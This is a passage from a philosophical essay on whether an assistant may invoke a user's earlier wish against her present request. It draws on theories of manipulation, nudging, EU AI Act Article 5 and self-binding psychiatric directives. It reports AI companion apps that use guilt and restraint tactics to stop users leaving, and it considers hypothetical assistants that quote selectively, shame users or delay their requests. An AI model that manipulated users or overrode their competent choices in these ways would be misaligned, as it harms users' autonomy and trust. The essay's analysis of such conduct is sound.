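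Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They measured the average size of people's changes, whether up or down, and found that people had underestimated it. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, got the same result with this method. People predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced one of 0.97. But when Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that people had on average expected more improvement than they got. The two teams were mostly answering different questions, and a gap of 0.15 points on an eleven-point scale is small under either interpretation.

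More recent work suggests that people underestimate how much personality changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and participants placed the main personality traits among the most stable. But surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries showed that average levels of these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and sometimes more. The 887 Americans were rating people in general, so the result doesn't show that individuals misjudge how much they themselves will change.

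This evidence is a modest reason to distrust very old statements. It has little bearing on Dana's statement, which is six months old, because nearly all of these studies asked about periods of a decade or more. It could matter more if an assistant had kept her messages for ten years. It also applies to her decision in September. If the client wants her weekends for the next five years, she may be overestimating how long the work will appeal to her.

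### Does this reward temptation?

The main objection to letting the present choice decide is that it favours whichever desire is strongest when the client writes. People often abandon sensible plans when the time comes to carry them out, and an assistant that always follows the latest request will help them do so.

Parfit describes one way this can happen. People tend to care less about rewards that are further away, and their concern falls most steeply over the near future. A simple formula with this shape is *V* = *A* / (1 + *D*), where *A* is the reward's value when it arrives, *D* is the delay in weeks and *V* is how much the reward attracts someone now. Suppose saying yes to the client would give Dana pleasure worth 6 that day, but she would have to give up a free weekend worth 10 two weeks later.

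| When Dana compares them | Pleasure of accepting | Free weekend |
|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks before the offer | 6 / 25 = 0.24 | 10 / 27 = 0.37 |
| On the day of the offer | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 3 = 3.3 |

In March Dana prefers the free weekend and in September she prefers to accept, although the value of neither option has changed. Someone who discounted the future at a constant weekly rate would not switch like this. If Dana's request comes from such a reversal, it is misleading to say that she has moved on from her March wish, because she would probably wish the same thing again about next spring.

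The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people try to protect their plans from such reversals. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he describes asking for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late movie. When he plans an evening or a holiday, he normally wants his later preferences to prevail, but here he wants to defeat them. He writes that people in this position act as if two selves took turns in command, though he would rather not say whether there really are two.

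If both selves ask a friend for help, the friend has to decide, in Schelling's words, "which side we are on". People often take this as a question about which self is authentic. Many cases seem easy. Friends take the car keys from someone who is drunk, and they ignore the drowsy request of a person freezing in the woods to be left alone. Schelling notes that when someone has asked for help in advance, people usually feel obligated to the earlier, sober self.

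Schelling's hardest example for this view is a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith prepares to seal the wound with a hot iron. Ahab begs them not to. Schelling insists that Ahab is fully alert and understands the stakes until the iron touches him, yet nobody doubts that the sailors were right to ignore him. If a competent person's present choice always settled the matter, the sailors should have let him go.

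The example shows that the view needs an exception, but Dana's email is a very different case. Ahab might have died, he still wanted to live, and the sailors could be almost certain that he would soon be glad of what they had done. Dana could lose a weekend, she can turn down the next project, and the assistant can't be that sure how she will feel.

Schelling also doesn't think the self that makes the plans is always the one to support. He admits he isn't impartial about people who refuse to get up in the morning, because he writes only when he is awake and "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". Similarly, if Dana wrote her March sentence after an exhausting weekend, the side of her that enjoys the work may have had little influence on it. Schelling adds that people who bound themselves to a programme of exercise or piano practice might end up bored and regret it. Coming earlier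 or sounding more disciplined doesn't make a wish more authentic.

The best reply to the objection is that a competent person may be mistaken and still be the one to decide. This reply doesn't depend on finding the authentic self. Medicine largely works on the same principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors must ultimately defer to patients who have the capacity to make the decision in question. A doctor can think a refusal is foolish and say so, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to override it. If being right gave someone authority over Dana's weekends, any sufficiently wise friend could take charge of them. Dana may well be giving in to temptation in September, but that doesn't mean the assistant should decide for her.

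The objection does show that the assistant has a reason to care about more than Dana's strongest desire at the moment. Giving in to temptation is bad largely because people regret it afterwards, and Dana's regret would depend on what she wants in October, not what she wanted in March. Her statement in March can help predict whether she will regret the project, as can how she felt after the last project. An assistant can use her statement as evidence without treating it as an instruction.

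On a strict version of the view, the assistant should write the email without mentioning March. The argument doesn't require this, because the assistant can remind Dana of something she may have forgotten and still leave the decision to her. The argument is much stronger against delaying the email, weakening it or asking her to justify herself first. Whether the assistant should mention March depends partly on whether doing so would inform her decision or only make her uncomfortable about changing her mind.

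## The view that it is manipulation

People who call this manipulation can accept that the assistant is telling Dana the truth when it says that in March she wanted to stop taking weekend work. They object to how the reminder affects her. It might bring back a reason she had forgotten, such as how exhausted she was in the spring. But she might also turn the project down only because accepting would make her feel inconsistent, and that feeling has no bearing on whether the project is worth a weekend. How often guilt and inconsistency change people's choices is a question for psychologists.

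A true quotation can also mislead by what it leaves out, as the March sentence would if Dana said in June that one weekend a month would be fine. The wording alone may not show which kind of reminder she is getting. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. Telling them apart requires an account of what makes influence manipulative, and philosophers have proposed several.

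### Four reminders

Suppose that the assistant writes the email Dana asked for and adds one of these above it:

- A plain mention: "In March you told me you wanted to stop taking weekend work."
- A selective quotation: the same sentence, although the assistant's notes also contain her June remark and one from July about missing this client. It leaves those out because they would make her less likely to decline.
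- A shaming quotation: "In March you wanted your weekends back. You should be embarrassed at how little that meant."
- A timed reminder: the plain sentence again, from a company that also sells a course on burnout. Its software has found that tired users are likelier to buy the course after seeing an old wish, so it brings up such wishes only late at night, when Dana happens to be writing.

The shaming quotation resembles Klenk's example of a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal."

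### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups. Some theories hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The standard example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, where a hidden message makes someone buy a Coke without considering whether to. None of the four reminders works like that, since Dana reads a sentence and can think about it. Nagging and guilt trips don't bypass reason either, yet most people would call them manipulative, so this standard seems too strict. A looser standard that counted every influence that isn't rational would mean that anyone who dresses up for a job interview is manipulating the interviewer.

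Other theories treat manipulation as trickery. In Noggle's early version, from 1996, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for their choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with unwarranted suspicion. On this account, the selective quotation is wrong, even though every word is accurate, because it encourages Dana to believe falsely that she has wanted one thing all year.

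The company might reply that an assistant has to select some statements, since it can't repeat everything Dana has ever typed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man who uses the crowding as a chance to push his rival for a job out of the door can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

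Shame is harder for trickery theories to classify, because their supporters disagree about whose standards count. Suppose the assistant's designer sincerely believes that people who break resolutions should be ashamed. If the manipulator's own standards count, shaming Dana isn't trickery, because the designer wants her to feel what the designer thinks she should feel. If objective standards count, shaming her is trickery, as long as taking a weekend job is nothing to be ashamed of.

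On a pressure theory, it doesn't matter whether Dana deserves the shame. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is best but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, so the doctor hasn't coerced anyone, but refusing would be awkward. Shaming Dana likewise makes it unpleasant to send the email, and making her answer questions before she gets the draft would make it harder. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for deliberately making something harder than necessary in order to discourage it. The selective quotation puts no particular pressure on her, though, and most philosophers who write about pressure regard pressure as only one form of manipulation.

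Noggle's Mistake Account (2025) proposes that trickery and pressure both lead people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. If Dana thinks the project is worth taking but turns it down to escape the shame, the assistant has caused her to act against her better judgement. If she thinks she should decline and is about to give in to flattery, the same words might prevent that mistake. The verdict therefore depends on what she believes in September, which the assistant doesn't know.

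Pressure may not always work through akrasia. Someone who gives in to a nagging colleague may reasonably judge that peace and quiet is worth the concession. The colleague has still manipulated them, even though they made no mistake.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects someone's decision in a way that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias, a fear or tiredness. They can do this more precisely the more they know about the person, so a digital trail is useful to them.

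By this definition, the selective quotation and the timed reminder are both manipulative, because Dana can't see the missing remarks or the sales figures behind the timing. Quietly rewriting her email would be an even clearer case. The shaming quotation isn't manipulative, because she can see exactly what the assistant is doing, and Susser and colleagues think that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other influence. If she gives in, she still makes the decision herself, though for a bad reason.

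Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one example, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers dangerous. He repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In an example of Klenk's own, Zaire, who works in online marketing, knows exactly why she sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children, but the advertisements make her start to wonder.

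Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If Dana remembered what she said in June, the selective quotation would no longer be manipulative, even though the assistant had done the same thing. People who accept the definition might then conclude that users should learn to be more alert, when the company ought to change its behaviour. Supporters could avoid this by counting attempts at hidden influence as manipulation, but Susser and colleagues use the word only for attempts that succeed.

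### Not caring whether she sees a reason

Klenk proposes a definition that covers both open and hidden cases. *M* acts manipulatively towards *S* if and only if:

- *M* wants *S* to do, think or feel *b*, and uses method *m* to bring this about; and
- *M* disregards whether *m* shows *S* any reasons that *S* may have for *b*.

In Dana's case, *M* is whoever runs the assistant, *b* is turning down the project and *m* is the reminder. A company could believe that free weekends would be good for her and still manipulate her, if it would have used any sentence that worked. Parents often influence small children this way, and Klenk suspects that doing so is often permissible.

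Under this definition, the plain mention isn't manipulation if the assistant brings up March so that Dana can consider what she said. But the same sentence would be manipulation if the company had tried twenty messages on thousands of users and kept this one only because it produced the most refusals. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to show the person their reasons. With that aim, the assistant would have included the remarks from June and July, and it wouldn't have waited until Dana was tired.

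This approach is useful for assessing software, which may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different designs and keeps whichever increases the behaviour its owner wants. Such an algorithm could end up using guilt trips that nobody planned. Some philosophers would deny that this is manipulation, and others would call it manipulation only in a loose sense. Klenk would count it as manipulation if showing people their reasons played no part in why the algorithm kept the method.

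Klenk acknowledges that the definition may cover too much. If language models are indifferent to reasons in general, everything they write to influence someone might count as manipulative, and the word would no longer separate good uses from bad ones. Engineers would also need a more exact definition of revealing a reason before they could test for it.

### Sunstein's account

Sunstein's earlier definition, from 2016, was that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Which influences this covers depends largely on what counts as sufficient. For example, a passenger who shouts to warn the driver of a crash leaves no time for reflection but does nothing wrong.

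Sunstein has since published a book, *Manipulation* (2025). In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation "a form of trickery" that shows no respect for people's ability to think a choice through. As a joking example, he tells the interviewer that he will be sad if people don't like the book, and that with two children and two dogs he doesn't know how he'll cope. The example relies on guilt, so he would presumably count the shaming quotation as manipulation too, although "trickery" is an odd word for something so open.

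According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation. He proposes a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, and he thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the cases that governments should regulate.

### Where the accounts disagree

None of these writers discusses Dana's email, but their definitions suggest the following answers to whether each reminder manipulates her.

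| Account | Plain mention | Selective quotation | Shaming quotation | Timed reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | No | No | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes, if the shame is out of proportion | If tiredness makes her give the wish too much weight |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Inducing mistakes | No | Yes | If she feels undue shame or acts against her judgement | If it leads her into a mistake |
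| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carelessness about reasons | Only if the company chose it just because it works | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Disrespect for reflective choice | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Under these definitions, simply mentioning a past statement is not manipulation. Calling every such reminder manipulative would require a much broader definition, which would probably also cover a friend who asks, "Didn't you want your weekends free?"

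The disagreement over the shaming quotation is partly about what people object to when they complain of manipulation. Open shaming is a different wrong if they object to being secretly steered, but seeing the tactic makes little difference if they object to someone playing on their feelings instead of giving them reasons. The second objection seems closer to Dana's complaint, since she could recognise the tactic, resent it and still delete the email.

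The timed reminder has the same wording as the plain mention, but several accounts treat the two differently. Neither Dana nor an outside reviewer with a transcript of the conversation could tell them apart without knowing how the company decided when to show the message.

### Manipulating someone into keeping a resolution

Even if a reminder is manipulative, it might be justified. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Many people think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the ability to run one's own life, but Irving seems to be supporting a decision Tonya made autonomously.

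A common response is that Irving's act is wrong in one respect but justified on balance. It would have been better to help Tonya without manipulating her, and the tactic temporarily interferes with her autonomy even if it increases it overall. The philosopher Massimo Renzo goes further, arguing that someone who manipulates a person into achieving her own goal still fails to treat her as free to decide whether to pursue it. In his view, the manipulator has adopted her success as their own goal and imposed it on her.

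Sarah Buss, another philosopher, doubts that autonomy is the main issue. She points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that people tolerate and even value a good deal of manipulation, for example in courtship. Her argument is a good reason not to treat every appeal to Dana's feelings as an attack on her freedom. But it doesn't help the assistant's case much, because Dana asked it for an email, which is a situation unlike courtship.

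Tonya's case does little to justify shaming or misleading Dana. Tonya is in danger, while Dana risks losing a weekend. Tonya is also stipulated to have made a real decision and to be backsliding now, but the assistant doesn't know whether Dana is backsliding. The assistant can also be honest with Dana by telling her what she said and letting her decide.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

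The best-known defence of influencing people for their own good is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008). A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes one option more likely without ruling out the others, such as by putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. The aim, which Sunstein repeats in *As Judged by Themselves* (2016), is to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". By this standard, a reminder that works partly through discomfort could still be acceptable, because it would serve Dana's aims rather than the assistant's idea of a good life.

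The standard leaves open which of Dana's judgements counts. In March she thought free weekends would make her better off. In September she is about to accept the project, which suggests that she now thinks otherwise. The relevant judgement may instead be the one she would make with full information, full attention and complete self-control, but she has never made a judgement under those conditions.

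The economist Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the standard, and that the book would have been less persuasive if Thaler and Sunstein had kept to one. His more basic objection is that people's preferences often depend on how a choice is presented, and psychology gives little reason to believe they have a settled set of "true" preferences that removing their errors would reveal. If Dana wants the project when she thinks about the client and wants her weekend when she thinks about March, there may be no fact about which she really prefers. An assistant that claimed to serve her true aims would then be choosing between these two preferences for her.

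Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replies by distinguishing three situations. Often people already have a clear preference and a nudge helps them satisfy it, as a map helps someone reach a place they have chosen. Others have a problem with self-control, and many readily admit it. Sometimes, though, people would be content with either of two results, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterwards. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who automatically gets a cheap health plan, prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world she automatically gets an expensive plan and prefers that one.

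Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't give a single answer for Mary. He suggests looking directly at what would make people's lives go better, or at what well-informed people choose when they have to choose for themselves. He thinks the other two situations are common enough for the standard to remain useful.

That reply is convincing for many nudges but is of limited help in Dana's case. If she forgot about March, or has often complained that she can't say no to clients, a reminder probably serves her by her own standards. If she has no settled preference, she may be glad in October that she declined, but she might have been just as glad if she had accepted. In that case, her satisfaction couldn't show that the assistant was right to influence her, because the influence would have helped produce it. The "as judged by themselves" standard is a good reason to give her the information,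 but not to choose the version most likely to change her mind.

### When the provider gains

The defence is weaker still when someone else profits from the result. AI companion apps provide the clearest evidence that this is a practical concern. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Saying goodbye is a present choice, and a company that earns more when users stay has an interest in reversing it.

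The researchers used a language model to play the user in 1,200 conversations across six popular apps, and had it say goodbye at the end of each one. In more than a third of cases, the companion responded with an emotional tactic. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss, while others ignored the goodbye or wrote as though they were physically holding the user back. One app, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so companies can evidently build companions without them.

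The team then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactics increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. People mostly stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Needy or controlling messages also made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it.

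The study shows that emotional appeals can work on people who resent them, which fits Klenk's claim that manipulation needn't be hidden. The conversations were brief, though, and the companions weren't quoting old statements. Because people can resent an appeal and still respond to it, a company can't cite continued use as proof that users welcomed the influence. A companion with a long memory could make the same appeal more personal, for example by reminding someone who is leaving that they once called it their only friend.

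Judging one conversation at a time may also miss manipulation. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that AI systems that act like caring companions often do harm through a pattern of replies, each warm and reasonable on its own. One danger they describe is "stealth influence", in which the system shapes a user's decisions without the user noticing. If Dana's assistant reminded her of old wishes only when she was about to do something that took her away from the app, she would have good reason to object even if every reminder were accurate. Removing the emotional language wouldn't necessarily help, since Xu and colleagues point out that a cooler reply can do the same damage.

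### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but its definition is narrower than most of the philosophers'. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

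A distorting effect can be enough, so a company can't clear itself merely by showing that it didn't intend to distort anyone's choices. This partly answers the worry about algorithms that produce guilt trips by trial and error.

The European Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reasons, but it should be open about its aim, give people relevant and accurate information, and leave them able to assess it and choose freely. A plain mention of March, with the date and a finished draft below it, fits that description well. Dana doesn't know what the assistant left out of the selective quotation or why it timed the reminder for that hour, so those two tactics fit the description badly.

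Even so, neither would likely break Article 5, since losing a weekend's income or buying an unnecessary course is probably not significant harm. A companion that used someone's old confessions to keep them from seeking help in a crisis would be a much stronger case of a violation. Ordinary consumer law against misleading and aggressive selling is more likely to apply to the burnout course.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act, but they don't bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what Article 5 means, so a company that follows the guidelines could still lose a case.

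## The view that the person must have asked for it

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He blocked his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to tie him more tightly if he begged them to let him go. When he did beg, two of them added more rope. They untied him once the ship was out of earshot.

The crew ignored what Ulysses wanted at the time, yet few readers think they wronged him. If they had tied him up because he once mentioned being afraid of the Sirens, he would have had good reason to complain. According to the view that the person must have asked for it, the assistant may likewise hold Dana to her March statement only if she told it to, however sensible the statement was.

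### How people bind themselves

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to work out what self-binding is. In Elster's definition, people bind themselves when they carry out one decision in order to make it more likely that they will carry out another one later. Elster added some conditions:

- The earlier act has to start a process in the outside world, so making up one's mind very firmly doesn't count.
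- It can't work merely by giving the person more options later.
- It has to be easier than the later decision would have been without it. Ulysses could order the ropes calmly, but he couldn't have resisted the song.
- It has to be something the person does, rather than something they fail to do.

Dana's March sentence started a process in the outside world, because the application stored it and found it again in September. But she didn't type it to control what she would do then. If the assistant uses it to delay her email, the company has turned her remark into a restraint. Elster noticed a similar confusion about constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). People often describe a constitution as a society binding itself, but the people who write it may mainly be binding others.

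### A wish, a resolution and an instruction

Dana expressed a wish when she said, "I want to stop taking weekend work." She would have made a resolution if she had said, "I've decided to take no weekend jobs after April." The philosopher Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that people form resolutions partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. Someone who reconsiders a resolution as soon as temptation arrives defeats its purpose.

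Holton calls this weakness of will and, unlike many writers, distinguishes it from akrasia. A person who gives up a resolution too readily is weak-willed, even if they have convinced themselves that they are right. Temptation often changes people's judgment in this way. By the time Dana asks for the email, she may sincerely think that this project is worth a weekend, although she would have disagreed an hour before the offer came.

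Holton thinks it is sometimes rational to keep a resolution without reconsidering it. If Dana has lost her weekday job since March, she has good reason to reconsider, but if a client has merely flattered her, she is facing the kind of pressure the resolution was meant to resist. This seriously challenges the view that the present choice decides, because a sincere judgement in September may be a poor reason for Dana to abandon her plan.

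Still, Holton's argument is about what Dana should do. Someone who hears a friend resolve to give up smoking doesn't gain the right to hide the cigarettes unless the friend asks them to. Only that request gives them a part in enforcing the resolution.

An instruction has its own problem, because whoever can bind can also release. As Thomas Hobbes put it in *Leviathan* (1651), a person who is "bound to himself only is not bound". If Dana can cancel her instruction, she will probably do so when she is tempted, but if she can't, the assistant is overruling a competent adult.

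There are two ways around this. Other people can refuse to release someone who has temporarily lost the ability to decide, which is how psychiatry uses Ulysses contracts. Or the person can set terms for their own release, such as a waiting period, as many phone limits do.

### A directive in psychiatry

In a self-binding directive, a person asks clinicians to admit or treat them during a future episode of illness, even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike an ordinary advance directive, it "cannot be revoked under the circumstances" for which the person wrote it.

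Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a man they call P, who wanted to arrange his treatment in advance. P was 48, had worked as an electrician and had been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode, he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. Doctors usually waited until he was very ill before treating him against his will, and he wanted them to act earlier.

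P listed the signs that an episode was starting, including fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Few of these would worry a doctor who didn't know him, but they mattered in his case because P had seen what followed them.

Gergel and Owen propose that a directive should take effect only when the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. They cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. But mania usually builds gradually, and it can be hard to say when someone loses capacity. P wanted help at the first signs, when a directive could prevent the most damage but it is least clear that anyone may overrule him.

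*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) follows one directive from drafting to use. Jessica, a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, was about to start a new job and feared losing it if she became manic. She first worked on the directive with an independent facilitator. She then met her psychiatrist and a relative, who noticed that she was depressed. She still had capacity but seemed to find it hard to imagine recovering, so they postponed the meeting until she was better.

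The finished document said that when she was manic she spent a lot of money, slept badly and invited strangers into her life. It said that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic", and it named the drugs she was most likely to accept. It also contained her psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity when she made it.

When Jessica began to relapse, she agreed with the plan. As she became more manic, she rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, and clinicians who had only her word for it might have disregarded the plan. But she had added a note saying that her depression had lifted and she was thinking clearly again. Her clinicians detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, after recovering, she said they should follow the wishes she expressed when well, and she kept the self-binding clause.

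Jessica's later approval is better evidence than gratitude alone because she had asked for the intervention beforehand. Without such a request, approval is weaker evidence, since people may come to approve of almost any influence that has changed them. Her case can't show how often such directives turn out well, because the researchers chose it partly for its clear illustration of self-binding and her keenness to tell her story. Directives can also easily go unused. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, and only two used the document to plan her treatment.

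### The law in the Netherlands and in England and Wales

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compare the Netherlands with Germany and with England and Wales, where no law provides for such directives. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, add details of how Dutch courts authorise treatment and how patients withdraw a directive.

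England and Wales now have a weaker instrument, the advance choice document. Section 44 of the Mental Health Act 2025 defines it as a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment, in case they later lack capacity. The table compares the two.

| Question | Dutch self-binding directive | Advance choice document in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
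| Who writes it? | A patient aged 16 or over, together with the clinician responsible for their care | The patient, with help where the local health body offers it |
| What capacity do they need? | An independent doctor must confirm that they have it | They must have it when they make the statement |
| What is the trigger? | Circumstances that the patient has described | Loss of capacity when admission or treatment is in question |
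| Who decides that it applies? | A judge, after an independent psychiatrist has reviewed the case | For detention, two doctors and usually a specialist social worker |
| What can it overrule? | A refusal of the care it specifies, up to a maximum duration | Nothing by itself, though it can inform a decision to detain |
| How does the patient withdraw it? | By the same procedure as for making it | Section 44 sets no procedure |

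The Dutch rule on withdrawal makes the directive binding. According to the law published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publication site, the patient, the clinician and the hospital's medical director all sign the directive. Changing or withdrawing it requires the same signatures and a new check of the patient's capacity. Someone who is well can therefore cancel it, but someone in the middle of a manic episode probably can't. The directive must also state how long it remains valid and when compulsory care has to end.

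These safeguards take time. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the ordinary Dutch procedure, in which a public prosecutor asks a civil judge to authorise compulsory care. The judge considers whether the patient has a mental disorder, whether it creates a risk of harm and whether the proposed care is proportionate. Scholten and colleagues report that authorising treatment under a directive can take more than four weeks, though a crisis can develop in days. A draft reform on the Dutch consultation site Internetconsultatie.nl includes a shorter court procedure.

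Few Dutch patients have a self-binding directive. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven who did, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient, whose directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", admitted that it was hard to tell when normal excitement became the start of mania. Another said her sister had warned the clinic that she was becoming ill. The staff had seen her the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within weeks it was clear that her sister was right.

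Some interviewees thought that directives also prevented compulsory care, because staff or relatives could remind patients of what they had written and persuade them to accept treatment voluntarily. A directive can therefore be useful as a reminder even if nobody enforces it. Unlike Dana, the patient has also agreed in advance to being reminded.

In England and Wales, patients can already ask to be assessed under the Mental Health Act when certain signs appear, as Jessica did. The new Act, which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, doesn't make such requests binding. Health bodies must arrange for people to get information about advance choice documents and help with making them, but according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), patients have no statutory right to one. NHS Providers, which represents health service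 trusts, says clinicians will have to "have regard" to the documents and give a reason if they don't follow them.

Section 44 did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025* does not include it among the sections due to start on 18 February 2026. In *The Mental Health Act 2025*, the law firm Hempsons expected most of the other changes to take about two years, because the government first has to write a new code of practice and staff need training.

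### What people with bipolar disorder say

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about these directives since the early 1980s, mostly without asking the people who might use them. For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% thought it was a good idea for someone's advance care plan to apply "even if they no longer agree with it" during an episode of illness.

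The researchers then analysed the answers of 565 people who had explained their views clearly enough. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favour, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) were against. The 82% is higher than 77% partly because unsure people were much less likely to give a usable explanation.

Among supporters, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that they wanted to die only when depressed, and that it would be unfair if doctors then withheld treatment they had asked for when well. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk, and 8% mentioned benefits such as greater control over their lives. Most supporters therefore based their view on their own better judgement when well, not on a belief that doctors knew best.

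About half of the opponents raised practical problems, for example that they might change their minds and forget to update the plan. Two in five said their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell, and the same proportion objected that the directives were disrespectful or violated their rights. Some gave more than one reason. One person enjoyed being manic and found it productive, but expected psychiatrists to press for hospital treatment anyway.

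The survey is good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want this option, but it doesn't show exactly how many. Only about 6% of those on the mailing list completed either this survey or a parallel one for carers, and most of those who answered were white, female and well educated. The question also began with the statement that some people thought the idea was good. Approving of the idea is also different from wanting a directive. According to van Melle and colleagues, 69% of people in the same survey wanted a self-binding clause in their own plan.

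### The disability-rights objection

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention on disability rights, has called for an end to involuntary psychiatric treatment. It argues that mental capacity is not an objective fact about a person, and that judgements about it are "contingent on social and political contexts". It considers it discrimination to take away someone's right to decide because others think they decide badly. A person doesn't lose this right by having signed something earlier. One opponent in the survey said that people who are "mad" still "have the right to make decisions even if they are bad ones".

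Gergel and colleagues reply that a ban would also take a decision away from people with disabilities. The Committee itself supports advance planning, and many people with bipolar disorder want to plan for involuntary treatment because they have learned what happens without it. For them, the directive is a way to exercise their legal rights during an episode when they can't do so directly.

The reply is a persuasive argument against banning directives altogether. If the Committee wants to protect people's control over their own lives, it needs a good reason to overrule those who have asked for this kind of help. But a clinician can't tell from the survey whether a particular refusal comes from illness or from a change of mind. The majority's preferences also can't justify binding the minority who value their thinking during an episode. A directive can have authority only over someone who chose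 it freely, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* recommends that a neutral party attend the drafting in case doctors or relatives apply pressure.

None of this allows an assistant to overrule Dana, since wanting the fee isn't a symptom of illness and even Dworkin's defence of earlier decisions leaves her free to change her mind. A Ulysses contract can work in her case only if a competent person could accept its terms.

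### Commitments that healthy people choose

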